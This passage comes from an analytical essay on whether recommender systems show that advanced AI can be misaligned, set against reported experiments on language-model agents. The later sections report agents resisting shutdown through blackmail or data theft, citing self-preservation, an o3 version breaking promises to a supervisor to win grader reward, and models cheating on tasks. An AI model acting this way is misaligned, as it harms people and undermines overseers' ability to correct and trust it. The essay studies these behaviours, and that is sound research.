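An engineer could use the predictor to plan. She could add one viewing of B to a new user's history and run the predictor again to get a new estimate for B. The sum of the two estimates would explain why a planner would show B twice. The recommender has the same estimates available but never adds them.

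Planning with these estimates can also go wrong because a predictor learns which events tend to follow others, regardless of why. Suppose the histories list only the items that each user clicked on, and few people have seen B. When shown B, about 8% of users who have never clicked on it do, compared with 20% of those who have clicked on it before. People may come to like B more as they see it, as in the original example. But the figures would be the same if 40% of users had always liked B and clicked on it 20% of the times they saw it, while the others never clicked on it. In that case, showing B twice to everyone would bring 0.16 clicks per user, fewer than the 0.20 from showing A twice. The platform could tell the two cases apart if it showed B at random and recorded every viewing.

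Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes passive models, which learn regularities from observations, from models that predict how an environment responds to actions. A click predictor predicts the response to the post being considered, but it has learned about the effects of earlier posts partly through passive observation. Zhu defines a world model so broadly that the predictor would count as having one. Under any definition, the predictor models only how likely users are to click, given what they did before, and not the company, its engineers or the computers it runs on.

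### Four systems compared

The table compares a click recommender with three other systems on the properties the arguments require. The planning recommender is one that learned from long-term reward.

| | Click predictor with a ranking rule | Contextual bandit | Planning recommender | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it chooses between | Single posts | Single posts | In effect, sequences of posts | Multi-step plans |
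| How much of the future counts | The next click | The next reward, plus the value of exploring | A session, or weeks | The length of the task |
| Goals it can take on without retraining | One | One | One | Many, described in words |
| What it can predict | The chance of a click | The next reward from each post | The long-run reward from each post | Much of what people write about, unevenly |
| How it copes with a new situation | Extends old patterns | Explores | Extends old patterns until retrained | Can make a new plan |
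| Does it represent its own shutdown? | No | No | No, but it may learn when users leave | Yes |
| Actions that could affect its shutdown | Posts | Posts | Posts | Whatever its tools and permissions allow |
| Does it beat the best humans at tasks that bring power? | No | No | No | At some of them |

The planning recommender is most like the chess robot when a user is about to close the app. Clicks stop when a session ends, so a recommender that learns from whole sessions will tend to show posts that keep people from leaving. Leaving is the equivalent of the off switch, and the recommender can influence it. But it learns to do this from millions of sessions that ended. Its logs contain no comparable record of engineers retiring a model because of the posts it showed, so it has no data from which to learn to resist them.

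The theorem by Richens and his colleagues doesn't apply to a planning recommender with only one goal. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender learned to show people opposing views first and agreeable ones later, but it couldn't have switched to another goal without retraining. A learned routine might be enough to achieve one goal. It is unclear whether such a system meets Shah's requirement that it make plans in new situations, or is closer to AlphaStar, which Carlsmith leaves as an open case.

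Language models are first trained much like click predictors, but to predict the next word instead of the next click. Zhu explains that this can teach a model so much about the world because text is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences. Text also describes companies, engineers and machines that people switch off. Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning and connect it to software tools.

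Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that the AI systems of the time lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. This is no longer true of language-model agents, which make plans, carry them out with tools, and can reason about their own shutdown. An agent with these abilities won't necessarily resist shutdown, since that also depends on its goals and how it weighs other considerations.

### Are these only differences of degree?

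Someone who defends the recommender example could reply that the table describes a scale, with click predictors at the bottom and language-model agents further up. Ngo treats each of his features as a spectrum, Carlsmith says that strategic awareness comes in degrees, and Lu and colleagues describe world models that differ in how much of an environment they cover.

The reply is right about several of the properties, including how far ahead a system plans and how much it can predict. But a gradual change in such a property can change behaviour abruptly. The chess robot gives up three wins to disable the switch and saves an average of three for each later day it counts. A robot that counts one later day is indifferent between disabling the switch and playing, while one that counts two will disable it. Before that point, a longer horizon makes no visible difference. So a system that doesn't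 resist shutdown may be close to the threshold or far from it.

A click recommender is far from being a goal-directed misaligned agent because it entirely lacks several of the necessary properties. Even a discount factor γ of 0.001 lets a gain one step later outweigh an immediate one if it is more than a thousand times larger, but a γ of 0 rules this out however large the later gain is. Having a lot of one property also doesn't make up for lacking another. AlphaGo became better than any human at Go, but that skill gave it no reason to protect its power supply, which isn't represented on the board.

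The reply is stronger as a point about engineering. Carlsmith allows that a planner could consist of many parts, none of which plans by itself. A company could keep its click predictor and replace the ranking rule with a program that simulates sequences of posts, adding each simulated response to the user's history before getting the next estimate. Choosing from 100 posts gives 10²⁰ sequences of ten, so the program would need shortcuts, but it could plan using the same predictor. Finding that a predictor has no goals therefore doesn't settle what a system built around it will do.

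### Large sequence models in ranking

Large sequence models could make such a program more effective. A transformer like X's takes a user's recent activity as input, so it can learn much more about how one action follows another than an older model that used a few summary statistics.

Zhu shows how a single sequence model can contain both a policy and a world model. It acts as a policy when it predicts the next action, and as a world model when it predicts what will follow a given action. In a platform's logs, the actions are the posts the platform showed, and what follows is the user's response. A model that learned to predict both could imitate the recommenders that produced the logs and forecast how users would react. X's ranker only forecasts users' reactions.

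Making a model larger doesn't by itself make it plan. In the two-item example, the history-tracking predictor's estimates are already exact, and the ranking rule still shows new users A. Scale improves the system's predictions, but the other rows of the table stay the same as long as the company scores one post at a time by the next response.

Engineers could also label every logged session with its total watch time, train a sequence model to predict the next post from the history and the label, and then run the feed with the label set to two hours. The model would favour posts that appeared in long sessions, including some that got few clicks themselves, and it would have learned this by supervised learning alone. It would also accept a goal as an input, though only a choice of session length. The method might lengthen sessions less than the engineers hoped, since some logged sessions are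 long only because heavy users watch for hours whatever they see.

X adapted its ranker from Grok, a language model. A ranker adapted in this way could inherit the language model's knowledge of the world if it reused the trained weights, but not if it borrowed only the network's design. With those weights, it might contain information about companies, engineers and shutdown. To meet Carlsmith's standard, it would also have to use that information in making plans, and there is little need for such planning when estimating whether someone will reply to a post.

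## What the example can support in an argument about advanced AI

A recommender that never plans can still be evidence for some claims about advanced AI. People draw four conclusions from the example, and each depends on different premises.

| Conclusion | Premises | Must the recommender have a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| A badly chosen metric, optimized at scale, can harm people | The metric differs from what users want on reflection; raising it changes what they see; the change makes them worse off | No |
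| If a weak optimizer does harm, a stronger one will do more | The metric stays wrong; getting better at raising it adds to the harm; people's ability to correct the system doesn't keep up | Not if "stronger" means better at ranking, but yes if it means finding new routes to an outcome |
| AI systems tend to seek power or resist correction | The system pursues a future outcome; it can foresee that people might stop it; it can do something about that | Yes |
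| Institutions are slow to fix a profitable misaligned system | The company gains from the mismatch; the people who bear the cost have little influence; a workable fix exists | No, though the company must have one |

### Misalignment as a mismatch

"Misaligned" can mean simply that engineers built a system to increase one thing while its users, on reflection, want another. Suppose a company restocks a vending machine according to sales, and most of the customers are trying to give up sugar. The machine is misaligned with its customers in this sense, but nobody would say it wants to sell sweets.

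In *Recommended Selves*, the philosopher Étienne Brown uses Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires to explain what it means to want something on reflection. A first-order desire is a spontaneous want, such as a smoker's craving for a cigarette. A second-order desire is one the person reflectively endorses, such as the wish to be rid of the craving. Brown argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behaviour that reveals little about those desires. A click on a celebrity video produces the same log entry whether the viewer is happy watching such videos or trying to stop.

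Users can try to correct the mismatch themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how much foresight this takes. In the model, a user's reflective side decides whether to open an item, and her impulsive side decides how long she stays. The recommender maximizes the time she spends.

Suppose tempting videos hold a user for 20 minutes and useful ones for 10, and she always opens the useful ones. If she opens tempting videos with probability f, the expected watch time from showing one is 20f minutes. The recommender will show useful videos instead only if f is below one half, so she has to turn down more than half of the tempting ones, even though she gets something out of each.

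The benefit comes later. Say a tempting video is worth 2 to her and a useful one 5, and the recommender switches for good after she has refused n tempting videos in a row. If she multiplies the value of each successive video by a further factor of γ, refusing is worthwhile when

5γⁿ > 2

If one refusal is enough, γ has to be above 0.4. If it takes ten, γ has to be above 0.91, which means looking about 11 videos ahead. Suppose she can also watch each tempting video and press a button to signal that she doesn't want more, which lowers her payoff by 0.5. If ten presses have the same effect as ten refusals, she has to look only about six videos ahead. Shirali proves that a critical horizon also exists in the full model, where the recommender infers each user's type and other people's behaviour affects that inference. Users who don't look that far ahead end up serving the recommender's objective,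 and a small sacrifice, such as pressing the button, greatly reduces how far ahead they have to look.

Shirali's recommender may plan ahead, but the mismatch doesn't depend on that. The comparison between 20f and 10 minutes involves only the next video, so a myopic recommender that ranks by expected watch time would make the same choice. The model also assumes, less realistically, that people always decide rationally what to open, but clickbait works because they often don't.

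What users want on reflection is also hard to measure. A Netflix engineer who commented on Vendrov and Nixon's essay didn't know how anyone would do it. People say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows, and if serving their stated preferences made more of them cancel their subscriptions, it would be unclear what they had really wanted. What someone wants can also change within a day. In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music at work but may want to hear a distracting singer they're a fan of in the evening.

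According to Brown, people form some second-order desires only when something prompts them to reflect, and recommendations can prompt this reflection by making users question who they are. A recommender may therefore help form the desires against which people later judge it.

These problems make the size of the harm uncertain, but they don't undermine the claim that a bad metric can do harm. Misleading thumbnails on YouTube are a clear enough case. Vendrov and Nixon tried to estimate the total harm. By their estimate, people spend 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, which adds up to 100 million years every year. If better-aligned recommenders would make that time 1% better, the present ones deprive people of the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually. But the 1% is a guess, and Vendrov wrote that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything.

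### Whether a stronger optimizer would do more harm

Russell's warning about more capable machines rests partly on their strength and partly on people losing the chance to correct a wrong objective. According to a review of *Human Compatible* published by AI and Faith, he says the standard model worked well while machines were stupid and had a limited scope of action, because people who had put in the wrong objective could probably switch the machine off, fix it and try again.

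Recommenders give mixed support to the idea that better optimization of a bad metric does more harm. Suppose 12% of users click on a clickbait post and 10% click on a useful one. A predictor with noisy estimates might show the clickbait 60 times out of 100, while a perfect predictor would show it every time. Better prediction increases the harm by two thirds, but the harm can't grow further once the clickbait fills every slot.

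A longer horizon could increase or reduce the harm a recommender does. It removes harms that lower the metric in the long run, such as clickbait that drives people away, and adds harms that raise the metric. Knowing that a weak recommender does harm therefore isn't enough to predict what a strong one would do.

*Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* (2023), by Leonard Dung, makes a similar inference from language models and game-playing agents. Dung argues that more capable systems could cause more harm when misaligned and should also be harder to align. His examples are closer than click predictors to the systems people worry about, so the inference requires less extrapolation.

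Some recent results suggest that alignment doesn't always get worse as models improve. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives automated misalignment scores for four of Anthropic's models, which fall as the models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, cautions that models' growing awareness of being tested makes the results harder to interpret. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* describes tests by the security startup Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while several other companies' models cheated in more than 10%.

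An agent that misbehaves less often can still do more harm. If one agent cheats on 4% of tasks and does $100 of damage each time, it does an average of $4 of damage per task. A more capable agent that cheats on only 0.8% of tasks but does $1,000 of damage each time averages $8 per task. Researchers disagree widely about the overall trend. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* describes an informal 2021 survey in which some AI safety researchers put the chance of serious risks from misalignment below 5% and others put it above 95%.

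### Seeking power and resisting correction

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. A click predictor with a simple ranking rule will show the posts that people are most likely to click on, whether or not advanced AI systems will resist correction. Its behaviour is therefore no evidence on that question. Even proof that feeds had radicalized millions of people would not change this, unless it also showed that the recommender had done so to achieve a goal.

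Tests on language-model agents are more relevant because these systems can represent their own shutdown. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports on scenarios in which an agent learns that someone is about to shut it down and can respond with blackmail, espionage or data theft. Qwen3-32B, an open model, behaved harmfully 54% of the time on average, and models in the study often gave self-preservation as a reason. When researchers trained a version of it on documents explaining the reasons for its intended values before teaching it specific behaviours, the rate fell to 7%. They have not tested whether the improvement survives heavy reinforcement learning.

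OpenAI mixed a small amount of reinforcement learning on beneficial traits into a model's ordinary training. The model became more open to correction, and it did better on tests of deception and reward hacking in areas that the added training hadn't covered.

These results support a conditional version of the claim. Some trained agents do act against shutdown in tests, but how often they do so depends heavily on their training, and nobody could have learned either fact by studying a recommender's feed.

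### Slow fixes

The claim about institutions concerns the company, so it doesn't require the recommender to have a goal. Vendrov and Nixon considered three reasons why recommenders might remain misaligned: a fix might not be worth much money, it might be very difficult, or it might be a public good, which companies underinvest in because others would share the benefit. They settled on a combination of the last two. They noted, for comparison, that Google didn't fund the image classifier AlexNet but invested heavily once others had shown that it worked. They guessed that 10 to 30 researchers working for three to five years could bring widespread adoption of aligned recommenders three years closer.

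This is a less cynical explanation than greed, and the known cases don't clearly support either. YouTube let misleading thumbnails fill the site before it stopped ranking by clicks. X left its feeds full of provocative replies until it changed one weight. Both companies eventually acted, and both had commercial reasons to. A better test would be a harm that a company knew how to fix but left alone because fixing it would cost money. Such cases are hard to identify because the evidence about what harm recommenders do is weak.

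How a company earns its money also matters. The Netflix engineer argued that a subscription service is misaligned with its customers only if what they spend money on doesn't match what they want. A platform that sells advertising lacks even this check, because its users aren't the ones paying.

suspected spinozist, a commenter on an online forum, sees a similar pattern in language models. The commenter couldn't think of many cases in which people had failed to align an existing system because the problem was technically too hard. Some failures followed predictably from developers' conflicting incentives, such as the intense sycophancy of one of OpenAI's GPT-4 models. The commenter also thought that people often dismiss worrying behaviour in ways that would be catastrophic with much more powerful systems.

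Recommenders are a good precedent for misalignment in advanced AI only when customers enjoy the misaligned behavior rather than complain about it. An agent that cheats on a programming task leaves a paying customer with broken code, so its developer has a reason to fix the agent. This fits AI researcher Yann LeCun's prediction, quoted by Transformer, that customers and regulators will press companies to get rid of unaligned systems. But Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. Its customers might be pleased with it, so its developer would have much the same incentive to leave it unchanged as a platform has with an engaging feed.

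### The example in public argument

Recommenders are a useful example because billions of people use them, and many have spent longer on a feed than they meant to. The example also shows that AI can harm people without being conscious or hating them, contrary to a common belief. Engineers can regret the result even when a system does exactly what they designed it to do.

But the familiar word "objective" makes it easy to slide from one claim to another:

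1. The recommender's objective is to get clicks.
2. A capable system with an objective will act against people who interfere with it.
3. So a more capable recommender would act against people who interfere with it.

The first statement is true if "objective" means the decision rule. The second is plausible only if "objective" means a goal and the system has the planning and knowledge discussed earlier. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the two statements use the word differently.

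The example also ties a claim about future agents to a dispute about social media. When Shah checked the four links Vendrov and Nixon gave as evidence of harm, he found two news articles, a study of what users believed about Facebook's algorithm, and a paper about phones that gave no reason to blame recommenders in particular. Someone who hears that recommenders prove AI is dangerous, and then learns how weak this evidence is, may reject the claim about future agents along with the claim about social media. That would be a mistake, because the case for worrying about future agents doesn't depend on whether recommenders harm people.

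Vendrov and Nixon worried that success in aligning recommenders would give people false confidence in AI generally, especially if the same methods failed on more capable systems.

Any flaw in the example matters more because it appears in *Human Compatible*, which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued partly as proof that top scientists now take AI safety seriously. Readers who find a flaw in one of the book's best-known examples may trust the rest less. A speaker can avoid most of this risk by using recommenders only to illustrate bad metrics and slow fixes, and by supporting claims about agents with evidence from agents.

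### Evidence from trained agents

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that test what a trained system is responding to. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They asked whether the model had learned to do what its users and developers wanted, or what it believed would earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. The two usually coincide, so the model's ordinary behaviour can't settle the question.

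The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The documents described only the preferences, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no examples to imitate. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but needed that tool to finish the task.

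| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking its promises at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents, so most of the difference comes from the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. That copy kept its promises even though its documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite.

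In the o3 experiment, the researchers changed what the model believed about rewards, and its behaviour changed to match without any reward for the new behaviour. Nobody could run this experiment on a click predictor, because it has no beliefs about a grader to change. Engineers can change which posts it favours by giving it different click data, but that directly retrains the behaviour they want to measure. Turner is right that reward need not become what a system aims at, but in these tests o3 increasingly acted on its beliefs about reward as training went on.

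The researchers checked their method on models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trying to please. Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, stresses that the results hold only for the kinds of task they tested. The results also don't show that o3 wanted reward for its own sake, since a model could seek its grader's approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

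The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Whether a model misbehaves also depends on context. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. It cheated on graded tasks but refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible.

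Other researchers are studying how such tendencies spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to the same question. In the simplest case, where training makes each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward, the equation is

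change in a trait's share = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

Suppose half of a model's answers are long, and long answers earn an average reward of 0.6 while short ones earn 0.4. The covariance between length and reward is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the share of long answers rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. Length doesn't have to cause the higher reward, since careful answers might earn more and also tend to be longer. In a small simulation, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* confirmed that a trait with no effect on reward spreads if it is correlated with something that does affect reward.

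The same arithmetic could describe a recommender's outer loop, in which late-night cliffhangers spread because the versions that show them win A/B tests. A trait can therefore spread by selection in a system that has no goals. But training can't make a trait more common if none of the system's outputs display it. A language model can already produce reasoning about what a grader wants, so training can make such reasoning more common. A click predictor outputs only click probabilities, which contain no such reasoning for training to select.

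Variety in training may also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to support the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, even when such reasoning is very rare at first. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests this would happen because training reinforces a widely applicable way of thinking in more situations. For example, if a strategy's odds double for each type of task on which it succeeds, a trick that works on one type gets one doubling. Working out what the grader will reward might succeed on every type, so its odds would grow about a million times after 20 types. Developers train language-model agents on many kinds of task with many graders, whereas engineers train a click predictor only to predict clicks.
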